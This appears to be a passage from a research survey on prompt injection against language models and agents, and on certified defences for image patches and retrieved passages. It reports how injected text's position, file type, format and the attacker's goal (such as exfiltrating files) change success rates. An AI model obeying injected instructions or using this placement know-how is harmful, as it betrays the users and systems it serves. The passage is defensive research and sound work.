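| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 73.5% |

A 20-word instruction takes up 10% of a 200-word passage and 0.5% of a 4,032-word document. Reducing the share this much barely changed one model's average, raised another's and lowered the third's. The questions and answers were the same in both versions, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated documents. However, it covers only three open models answering questions, and some individual results changed more than the averages did. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figure for one type of text rose from 43% to 58%.

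Liu, Jia and colleagues kept the injected text fixed and gave Llama-3.1-8B a paper's abstract, the abstract with two more sections, or the whole paper. The injection succeeded 92%, 93% and 98% of the time, respectively. Document length mattered much more with some defences. Against a version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate was zero with the abstract, 2% with two more sections and 78% with the whole paper. The researchers suggest that a long document may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or may change the relative positions of the trusted and injected instructions, but they could not distinguish these explanations with their experiment.

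There is less evidence from agents. Guo and colleagues compared the lengths of 15 files in coding projects with how often an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the text inserted into each file. Attacks tended to succeed somewhat less often in longer files. The rank correlation was -0.34, where -1 would mean that the success rate fell with every increase in length and 0 would mean no consistent relation. But if length had no effect, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 22% of the time (p = 0.22).

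With only 15 files, the correlation would have needed to be around 0.5 to pass the usual test of significance, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The files also differed in type, which itself affects success. Still, this result and the controlled experiments together suggest that the injection's share of the document is a poor predictor of success. This evidence gives no reason to expect that adding harmless text around an injection will protect a model that has no other defence.

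### Beginning, middle or end

Moving the same text within a document can have a large effect. In LongPIBench's code-review job, Llama-3.1-8B approved 13% of code changes when there was no attack, 53% when the injected message was in the first line, 85% when it was in the middle and 87% when it was in the last line. With 100 documents per condition, the margin of error is at most about ten points, so the 34-point difference between the first and last lines is real, but the two-point difference between the middle and the last line may be chance. Position mattered less in the other jobs. The attack's success rate rose from 62% at the front to 70% at the end with emails, and was 100% at every position with CVs.

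Guo and colleagues also moved a fixed text within each file, message or page, and found that it worked best at the end. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the text, so agents that stopped reading early did not affect the comparison. They attribute the result to recency, since the last thing the model reads is closest to its next action. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same pattern in models without tools. A distracting task added to the user's prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 48.7 points at the start, 52.5 in the middle and 60.4 at the end.

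Two other studies show that placing text at the end is not always best for the attacker. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) placed text in the README files of ten software projects, in one plain and one specially formatted version, and measured how often the assistant obeyed it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested whether text in a document could plant an entry in an agent's memory, using an attack adapted to a defence that marks untrusted text, with that defence in place.

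| Study and setting | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, plain text | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, special formatting | 6% | 7% | 20% |
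| *Hidden in Memory*, entries about the model's behaviour, Kimi-K2.6 | – | 58% | 3% |
| *Hidden in Memory*, entries about the model's behaviour, GPT-5.5 | – | 8% | 4% |

The README study suggests that an assistant which meets a plain instruction late in a file has already read enough to treat it as documentation. This is the opposite of a recency effect, and both explanations are guesses, because nobody has traced the behaviour inside the models. The experiments do show that position can change an attack's success rate several times over, even when length stays the same, and that the best position depends on the model, the form of the text and any defence in use. A developer therefore can't make an agent safe by checking only the ends of documents.

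### The same words in a different file

The type of file or message that carries the text matters too. Guo and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to measure this. They built 30 long tasks in coding, tool use and office work, with 36 places where an attacker might insert text and 24 attacker goals. Scripts, rather than another model, checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

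In coding tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the inserted text 2.6 times as often on average when it was in a README or a to-do list as when it was in a code or data file. The table shows the three goals with the highest success rates.

| Location of the text | List the computer's files | Write database code with a security flaw | Copy a file of account details |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% |
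| To-do list | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |

One plausible reason is that people write READMEs and to-do lists to tell other developers what to do, so an instruction is normal there but would be out of place in a table of temperatures. Guo and colleagues describe the pattern as agents trusting some parts of their environment more than others, but they inferred this from the agents' behavior, without examining the models' internals. The most effective locations also varied between models. In tool use, GPT-4o was most easily redirected through web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro through shared documents and calendar entries.

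The attacker's goal mattered even more than the location. Within the README, success ranged from 86% for listing files to zero for deleting a sensitive file. When attacks failed, the model usually ignored the text rather than refusing. In tool-use tasks where GPT-4o read the text and the attack failed, it ignored the text 81.3% of the time and explicitly refused 0.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 refused 33.2% of the time when attacks on it failed and ignored the text in the rest. An agent that ignores the text without recognising it as an attack may be less dependable than one that does recognise it, although the study did not test this.

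The results from *GitInject* fit this pattern. Every rewrite worked in the configuration file, which exists to give the agent instructions, while a description of a proposed change is something for the agent to assess. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested systems that write compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time when the text was in a source document and 73.2% when it was added to the prompt itself. An attacker who can add to the prompt has more access than one who can only edit a document, so the second figure is an upper reference point, not a measure of ordinary indirect injection.

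The choice of model can matter more than any of these factors. With Guo and colleagues' fixed text, success in coding tasks ranged from zero for the two Claude models to 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in a much larger study, which ran 41,824 attacks on agents that work through a computer's command line, using 19 models and 40 tasks. Average success was 19.6% as judged by another model, and individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test correlated only weakly with attack success (-0.28), so a buyer can't assume that the more capable of two models is safer.

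### How early the agent meets the text

An attacker may control the result of only one of an agent's tool calls. Rashidi tested how much it matters which call that is. He wrote 20 short office tasks, such as checking a calendar or finding a report, and inserted the attacker's text into the result of one tool call, from the first to the fifth. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and an attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in an action the agent requested.

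| Tool call carrying the text | Successful attacks, out of 20 | Runs in which the agent reached the text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 (60%) | 18 |
| Second | 4 (20%) | 7 |
| Third | 2 (10%) | 7 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 |

The fall from 60% to zero may reflect how rarely the agent read the attacker's text in later trials (see the last column), rather than growing resistance. Every task needed at most three tool calls, and the agent often finished with fewer, so in most of the later trials it never read the text. When it did, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 runs at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These numbers are too small to show whether the model became harder to redirect as it worked. Rashidi also found that raising the maximum number of turns from three to seven barely changed the results, since the agent usually had no reason to continue.

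The same tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no successful attacks. In 9 of the 20 trials at the first call, the model answered without using a tool, so it never read the inserted text. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and never followed the instruction. Its perfect score therefore reflects both resistance and a tendency to skip tools, and an agent that doesn't check the calendar may also give a wrong answer about it.

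Guo and colleagues separated order from exposure by counting only runs in which the agent had read the text. They ran one office task 1,440 times on GPT-5.4, presenting its four sources of information in all 24 possible orders. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the attacker's source first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% third and 4.9% last. The margins of error overlap, so any effect of order was probably small in this task, though rates this low would make a modest effect hard to detect. In contrast, *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that attacks in its simulated environments consistently succeeded more often when agents met the text at an earlier step. The disagreement may come from differences in the tasks, models or attack texts.

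Two studies also looked at the length of the whole job. Guo and colleagues found attack success rates of 23.8% in coding jobs with one task, 12.2% in jobs with two or three and 10.7% in jobs with four or five. The groups contained different tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the test of reading order. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps in harmless runs tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.50), but within any one model, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero. If longer runs themselves made agents more vulnerable, the correlation within models should have been positive too, so the models that take more steps probably differ in some other way that affects their resistance.

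### What the page looks like to the model

Software can pass a web page to a model as the page's full code, as a description of the page as the browser displays it, or as only the words. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the choice affects models' compliance with instructions that people had actually put on the web.

Such instructions are rare but persistent. The main survey found them at about one in 124,000 of the web addresses searched. Further examples from two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Of the affected pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an instruction at that time. Fifty-four templates cover 95% of the examples, so the people who write these instructions reuse one another's wording or copy it from a common source. Very few of the examples resemble the attacks in agent experiments.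 Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, while 8,894 were meant to disrupt the model's work, most often by making it produce nonsense.

The researchers randomly chose 100 different instructions, each with a page it came from. They gave four forms of each page to 13 models, asked for a summary each time (5,200 runs in all), and checked each answer by hand.

| Form of the page | Runs that followed the instruction | Runs that failed with an error |
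|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Description of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors occurred because some pages were too long for some models, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an instruction. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against reading the low rates for page code and server responses as resistance. But the errors don't explain the whole difference. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate for page code only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The description of the displayed page caused few errors, and its rate was also well below that of plain text.

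A more likely explanation is that converting a page to plain text removes clues. The page code shows that an instruction was hidden from visitors, but in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) makes the same point about PDF files, where the layout may be the only evidence that a passage should not be trusted. These clues help only if the model uses them. Small models followed instructions in 8.0% of the plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups, and they rarely pointed out injections. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed the instruction.

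These percentages come from summaries, so they don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action. They are also far below the rates in LongPIBench, probably in part because most instructions on real pages were generic, while the benchmark's strongest message was written for the job the model was doing. The page forms can still be compared with each other, because the same 100 instructions appeared in each. A developer who strips pages down to their words, perhaps to save on processing costs, may make an agent more likely to follow hidden text even if the attacker changes nothing.

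## How certified patch defences turn a size limit into a guarantee

The area of an image patch and the length of an injected text don't reliably predict how often an attack works. A size limit can still be useful to a defender as the basis of a proof.

Researchers turned to proofs after defences without them had failed. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) retested two defences that looked for pixels likely to belong to a patch and smoothed or blanked them out. With Local Gradient Smoothing, a classifier kept 78% accuracy against a standard attack with a patch covering 2% of the image. When the attack took the smoothing into account, accuracy fell to 14%. With the other defence, Digital Watermarking, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. The attackers could put patches only in the corners of the image, so the test was not very hard.

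### What the attacker may do

The proofs in this research use the threat model given earlier for *PatchGuard*. The attacker can change one connected region of the image, in any position and with any content, as long as it is no larger than the defender has assumed. The region is usually a square and can cover the main object. The attacker has white-box access, knows how the defence works and succeeds by causing any wrong label.

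Chiang and colleagues point out that a proof for square patches also covers any other shape that fits inside the square. A long thin strip with the same number of pixels may not fit.

### Three early ways to limit a patch's influence

Chiang and colleagues produced the first certified defence against patches by calculating how a patch could affect each layer of the network. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, while each pixel outside keeps its known value. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a is a pixel outside the patch, with a value of 0.5, and b is a pixel inside it. The result must be between −1 and 2. Similar arithmetic gives a range for every unit in the next layer, and eventually for each label's score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other label's highest possible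 score, no patch at that position can make another label win. The picture is certified if this is true at every position.

However, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at the same time, even when no single patch could cause all of those values. The researchers had to train networks specially to keep the ranges narrow, which made them less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, their best network had a certified robust accuracy of 30.3% against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels (2.4% of the picture). With no attack, it labelled only 47.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with about 89% for a network of that design without the defence.

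Checking every position is also slow. A 5-by-5-pixel patch can sit in 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 photograph, while a 32-by-32 patch can sit in 37,249 positions in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, relied on voting instead. Their classifier receives one vertical strip of the picture at a time, with the rest blanked out, and votes for a label. The label with the most votes across all possible strips wins. A picture 32 pixels wide has 32 strips, because a strip that runs off one edge continues at the other. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 strips of width s, so a 5-pixel patch touches 8 strips of width 4. At worst, the patch moves all 8 votes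 from the correct label to one other label, which cuts the correct label's lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore guarantees that no patch of that size can change the result.

Earlier voting methods kept a random scatter of pixels instead of a strip. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from a 28-by-28 image, so those methods had to estimate the vote from a sample. There are few enough strips to try them all, which makes the certificate exact and is why the method has "de-randomised" in its name.

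On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi raised certified robust accuracy to 57.6% and accuracy without an attack to 83.8%. On ImageNet, certified robust accuracy against a 2% patch was only about 14% and accuracy without an attack about 44%, probably because a narrow strip rarely shows enough of an object to identify it among 1,000 categories. Local Gradient Smoothing also had 14% accuracy when Chiang and colleagues retested it, but a better attack might lower that figure, whereas it could not lower a certified one.

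*PatchGuard* used a similar idea inside the network. A classifier such as ResNet-50 combines many local features into its answer. Each feature can depend on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole 224 by 224 picture, so even a small patch can affect most of them. Xiang and colleagues used networks in which each feature depended on a much smaller region, such as 17 by 17 pixels. If these regions start 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 6 features in each direction, or 36 of the picture's 676 features.

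Those few features could still decide the result if their scores were very large, as when the patch added fifty points to "toaster" in the earlier example of a photograph with forty parts. PatchGuard therefore finds the group of neighbouring features that contributes most to each label and leaves it out of that label's total. In the example, "toaster" loses all fifty of its points, and "banana" wins with 38 after losing the part under the patch and one more.

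Making the patch less conspicuous doesn't help the attacker. A patch escapes removal only if another group of features contributes at least as much to the wrong label, and the defence removes that group instead. Either way, the wrong label ends up with no more points than it had outside the patch. The correct label can lose the points it had under the patch and those from its strongest remaining group. The defence certifies the picture if the correct label would still win after both losses, for every possible position of the patch.

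PatchGuard reached a certified robust accuracy of 26.0% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy without an attack was 54.6%, while the best undefended classifiers at the time scored between 80% and 90%. Both PatchGuard and Levine and Feizi's method obtain their proofs by preventing the classifier from using the picture as a whole, which causes it to make more mistakes.

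### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoided most of this loss by leaving the classifier unchanged and covering parts of the picture. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence tries a fixed set of square masks. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that wherever a patch of the assumed size sits, at least one mask covers it completely.

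1. It puts each mask on the picture in turn and runs the classifier on every masked copy. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. It keeps that mask in place, adds every mask in the set as a second mask, and runs the classifier again. If all the two-mask answers match the first mask's answer, it returns that answer.
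3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

Suppose a photograph of a banana contains a patch that makes the classifier label it "toaster". With 36 masks, the first round might produce "toaster" 33 times, "lamp" twice from masks that cover part of the patch, and "banana" once from the mask that covers all of it, so a majority vote would return "toaster".

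PatchCleanser instead tests the three minority answers by adding a second mask to each copy that produced one. On a copy that produced "lamp", one of the second masks covers the patch and the answer changes to "banana", so "lamp" fails the test. On the copy that produced "banana", the first mask already covers the patch, so the second mask only hides more of an ordinary photograph. If the answer is "banana" all 36 times, PatchCleanser returns "banana".

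### Why two rounds are enough

The guarantee requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, which a researcher can check before any attack. A pair can be the same mask twice, so the condition also covers every single mask.

The proof relies on the fact that a mask completely covering the patch hides every pixel the attacker changed. The attacked picture and the clean one are therefore identical once that mask is applied. By the condition above, the classifier's answer must be correct, and it stays correct if the defence adds any second mask.

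PatchCleanser can return an answer in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong label.

- **All first-round answers agree.** One of the masks covers the patch, so its answer is correct. Since the others agree with it, they are correct too.
- **A minority answer passes the second round.** One of the second masks covers the patch, so at least one of the two-mask answers is correct. They all agree, so the returned answer is correct.
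- **No minority answer passes, and the most common answer wins.** Suppose this answer were wrong. The mask that covers the patch gave the correct answer, which would then be a minority answer. It would have passed the second round, because every second mask leaves it correct, and PatchCleanser would already have returned it. The most common answer must therefore be correct.

The proof requires only a way to remove everything the attacker controlled and a classifier that can still classify correctly from what is left. It holds regardless of how the attacker made the patch or how the classifier works. Researchers have since adapted this reasoning to robots that choose actions, using masks, and to groups of text passages.

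### The masks for one photograph

The paper gives formulas for the size and spacing of the masks. Let n be the width of the picture, p the largest assumed width of the patch and k the number of mask positions along each side. The distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide (2.04% of the picture) and six mask positions per side:

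s = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33

m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64

The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction. The last step is shorter so that the final mask ends at the edge of the picture. A 32-pixel patch that extends beyond the first mask, which ends at pixel 63, must start at pixel 33 or later. The second mask starts at pixel 33 and covers it.

Six positions in each direction make 36 masks, so the first round takes 36 runs of the classifier. Certifying the picture takes 666 runs, 630 with pairs of different masks and 36 with single masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count for a grid of this size. In everyday use, PatchCleanser often stops after the first round, and it never needs more than those 666 different runs.

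Each mask covers about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks saves time but makes each mask larger. With two positions per side there are four masks, each 128 pixels wide and hiding about a third of the picture. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that a set-up with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per picture and had a certified robust accuracy of 62.2%, while a faster one took 79 milliseconds and had 44.3%.

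### How many pictures the proof covers

With a vision transformer, a widely used type of image classifier, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ImageNet test pictures correctly when there was no attack, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. Its certified robust accuracy against a 2% patch was 62.1%, more than twice PatchGuard's 26.0%. PatchCleanser labelled another 21.8% of the pictures correctly when there was no attack, but the proof does not cover them. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to pictures with several labels, still treated PatchCleanser as the leading certified defence for single-label pictures.

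The result depends heavily on the classifier and the pictures. Two other types of classifier had certified robust accuracies of 53.0% and 53.8% under the same conditions. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, the vision transformer reached 96.4%. Hiding part of a picture is less likely to cause an error when there are only ten possible answers.

A mask can hide all the important information in a picture when that information is in one place. On a speed-limit sign, for example, a limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80 when a mask hides the number. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With a classifier trained only on complete signs, it labelled 96.1% of clean pictures correctly, but certified robust accuracy was just 4.8%. With a smaller network, a single mask over the centre of the sign caused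 errors in 50% to 59% of cases, and the researchers could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs.

Retraining the classifier on signs with parts hidden, without changing the defence or its proof, raised certified robust accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.1% to 93.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the original PatchCleanser, since Xiang and colleagues also trained their classifiers on partly hidden pictures by default. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and tested 2,000 pictures, but a 55-point improvement is far too large to be a sampling error. Patch size alone clearly doesn't determine whether a guarantee is possible, because the classifier must also be able to find the answer in more than one part of the picture.

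### A faster method with a less complete proof

PatchCleanser needs many runs because it tests pairs of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) proposes a defence that needs only one round of masking. It arranges smaller, overlapping masks so that a chosen number of them, usually six, cover any possible patch. If every masked image gets the same label, CertMask returns that label. If the labels differ and one appears exactly six times, it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

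Lyu and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. This is 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. Their defence's ordinary accuracy was 84.5%.

The paper's four theorems assume one rectangular patch of known size and identical rectangular masks large enough to cover it. Under those assumptions, they prove when a mask covers a patch, how many masks are necessary, and that one of the paper's two mask arrangements uses at most twice the minimum. They don't prove that the voting rule returns the correct label during an attack, or that any particular number of pictures is safe from every permitted patch. Six masks may remove the patch and produce six correct answers, but the patch can still influence the answers from all the other masks. The theorems don't show that the correct label will appear exactly six times, or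 that it will win if it appears a different number of times. PatchCleanser uses its second round to settle this kind of disagreement.

The reported numbers also resemble those of a weaker guarantee. If a classifier gives the correct label under every single mask, an attack cannot change the label without making some of the answers disagree. This proves that a defence will detect the attack, but not that it will recover the correct label. Xiang and colleagues measured up to 74.3% against a 2% patch for Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that guarantees only detection. CertMask's result is very close, at 75.5%, but the masks differed in size, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

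Against a 3% patch, CertMask's certified robust accuracy was 78.6% when one mask covered each patch position and 74.0% when six did. If certification requires a correct answer with each mask applied on its own, an image has more chances to fail when there are more masks.

The time saving is also doubtful. CertMask's number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number, but CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks in the ImageNet test, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, which is more than the maximum of 666 runs PatchCleanser could need with its usual grid.

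The paper's results for large patches are also inconsistent. It reports a certified robust accuracy of about 62% with masks 120 pixels wide, but about 66.8% against patches 130 pixels wide, which would need even larger masks. Until someone publishes a proof that covers the voting rule, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure.

### Larger patches and more of them

The table shows how ImageNet results change with the assumed patch size. The PatchCleanser and CertMask figures are for vision transformers.

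| Defence | Accuracy with no attack (2% setting) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's strips | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask, as reported | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

Certified robust accuracy falls in every row because a larger patch leaves the defence less of the picture to rely on. With strips, a wider patch can change more votes. Once it can change more than half, it could overturn even a unanimous vote, so no picture can be certified. With PatchCleanser, a larger patch requires larger masks, and two of them together are more likely to hide whatever identifies the object.

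Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser against much larger patches, still using 36 masks. For a patch 64 pixels wide (8% of the picture), the formula gives masks 90 pixels wide, and certified robust accuracy was 46.1%. For a patch 112 pixels wide (a quarter of the picture), the masks are 130 pixels wide, and two of them can hide up to two thirds of the picture. Certified robust accuracy was then 20.5%. Ordinary accuracy stayed above 80% with the 130-pixel masks, because PatchCleanser can often label a clean picture correctly even when it can't certify it.

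A cautious defender can therefore assume a larger patch than is likely. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times the actual area, accuracy on unattacked pictures barely changed, though fewer pictures had a certificate.

Assuming too small a patch is more serious. In the worked example, the first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33. A 33-pixel-wide patch covering pixels 32 to 64 lies partly outside each of them, so no mask removes it completely and the proof fails at its first step. The attack may still fail, and the proof still holds for any patch that one of the masks covers, but the defender no longer has a guarantee that applies wherever the patch is placed.

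The shape and number of patches matter as well as their area. An attacker allowed any rectangle covering 1% of the picture can choose from thousands of shapes, including a line one pixel high that runs most of the way across. Xiang and colleagues showed that masks based on six rectangles are enough to cover all of these shapes. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified robust accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle and 68.2% against a 1% square.

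For two patches, the defence has to use masks in pairs instead of singly, and the certificate requires a correct answer under every combination of four masks. With a set of 36 masks, that increases the number of checks from 666 to 66,711. On the 500 pictures, certified robust accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square. The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases, but two patches can be arranged in many more ways, and the defence has to hide more of the picture to be sure of covering them. A corruption budget therefore has to include the number of pieces the attacker controls as well as their total size.

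### What a certificate means for a new picture

A researcher needs the clean picture and its correct label to check PatchCleanser's condition. Both are available in a test set, but not when a photograph arrives from a camera. The 62.1% figure is therefore an estimate of how well the defence will do on similar pictures. A user can't use it to determine whether the answer for a particular photograph is safe, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

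One possible solution is to run the same check on the new photograph, using the classifier's own answer in place of the correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this can never certify a successfully attacked version of a certified picture. The patch changes the classifier's answer and the mask that covers the patch changes it back, so the answers disagree and the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label, but it can't show the user that the label is correct. A clean picture that is hard to recognise can also fail the check.

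Zhou and colleagues designed a defence that can issue certificates for attacked pictures too, using combinations of up to four masks. It assumes that each picture is either clean or has a single patch of limited size. Its certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures was 35.1% for patches 16 pixels wide, which have about a quarter of the area of the patch in the worked example.

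## Extending certificates to retrieved passages and agent actions

The reasoning behind PatchCleanser's proof applies to text as well as pictures. A defence can leave out pieces of text, such as one of ten search results, and two of PatchCleanser's three authors later helped to build such a defence.

### How much one bad passage matters

Many AI systems, including AI search engines, search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the model's input before it answers. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker who gets a page into the search results controls one or a few of the passages, but rarely all of them.

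Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker controls more passages. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) altered facts in the retrieved passages that a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B used to check claims. The false text fooled the system 35.7% of the time with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, compared with a rate of 0.4% with none. These figures count only passages that had actually changed, because one editing method, when set to alter three passages, did so in just 6% of cases. The study tested only one small model, and the attacker inserted false facts rather than instructions. Still, the number of corrupted passages predicted success much better here than the length of injected text has in other studies.

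### Keeping the passages apart

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first certified defence for systems that answer from retrieved passages. In the paper's example, one of six retrieved passages is malicious. An ordinary system joins all six into one input, so the malicious passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG splits them into three groups of two and runs the model on each group separately. The malicious passage is in only one group, so the attacker can corrupt only one of the three answers.

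The corruption budget is the number of passages the attacker can corrupt, which is one out of ten in most of the tests. The attacker can write anything in a corrupted passage, at any length, and can place it anywhere in the search ranking. The attacker also knows the defence, the model's weights and the user's question.

For multiple-choice questions, the defence can then combine the answers by vote. Suppose each of ten passages forms its own group and one is malicious. If the nine clean passages give answer B six votes and answer C three, the attacker can raise C only to four, and B still wins. In general, the result is safe if the leading answer's margin among the clean passages is larger than the number of malicious passages.

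Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without the passages. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever was fewer. If nine passages produce an answer, a keyword needs two appearances, so a single malicious passage cannot get "Fuji" onto the list by repeating it. If only five do, one appearance is enough and the malicious passage can add "Fuji", so the defence depends on having enough useful passages.

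A second version combines the runs while the model is writing. For each new token, the model computes a set of probabilities from each passage, and RobustRAG adds them up. No probability can exceed 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the clean passages give "Everest" a total of 6.0 and the next most likely token 1.5, the attacker cannot change the choice. In longer texts, when the totals are close, the defence uses the token the model would have chosen without reading any passages.

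### What RobustRAG guarantees

Let a be the reference answer to a question, R′ the set of all responses that the attacker could cause, and M a function that scores a response. The guarantee is a number τ such that

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every r′ in R′

For a question with one right answer, τ is 1 if the response is proven correct under every permitted attack, and 0 otherwise. The average τ over a test set is the certified accuracy.

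The attacker could write endlessly many passages, but they lead to a limited number of keyword lists. Some keywords appear in so many clean answers that they always stay on the list, and others are so rare that the attacker cannot keep them there. Only the keywords in between depend on the attack. The researchers tried every combination of these, ran the model on each resulting list and recorded the worst score. If there were more than 15 such keywords, they counted the proof as failed.

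The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, when one of the ten passages was malicious. RealtimeQA is a collection of questions about recent news.

| Task | Result with no attack | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers (keywords) | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers (keywords) | 61% | 26% |
| Writing a biography (keywords, score out of 100) | 64.8 | 46.6 |

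With short answers on RealtimeQA, the undefended system scored 69%, so the defence did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy. It did lower the biography score, which was 78.4 for the undefended system. On RealtimeQA, certified accuracy was almost twice as high with multiple choice as with short answers, which suggests that a guarantee is much harder to achieve when the model can answer in its own words.

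The researchers also ran two existing attacks, one that inserts instructions and one that inserts false facts. Without the defence, the attacks on question answering and biographies succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time, and in many cases over 90%. With RobustRAG, they succeeded at most 15% of the time, and typically about 10%. Mistral still answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly under the instruction attack. The proof guarantees only 38%, so a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

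A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, so a certified response could still include other text that the attacker wanted. The certificate also depends on useful clean passages outnumbering malicious ones. When five of the ten passages were malicious, certified accuracy fell to zero. Putting more passages in each group generally improved ordinary answers but lowered certified accuracy, because each malicious passage then spoiled a larger share of the groups. The researchers tested only questions that a single passage could answer. The method has trouble with questions that require combining facts from two passages if those passages end up in different groups.

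### Later defences for retrieved text

RobustRAG's models are now old, and researchers have since tried to keep more of the information in the passages. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on RobustRAG, criticised it for losing information when it reduces answers to keywords or token probabilities. Their defence, *ReliabilityRAG*, gets a separate answer from each document, uses another model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other, and looks for the largest set of documents whose answers have no contradictions. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, because an attacker should find it harder to reach the top of the search results. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full.

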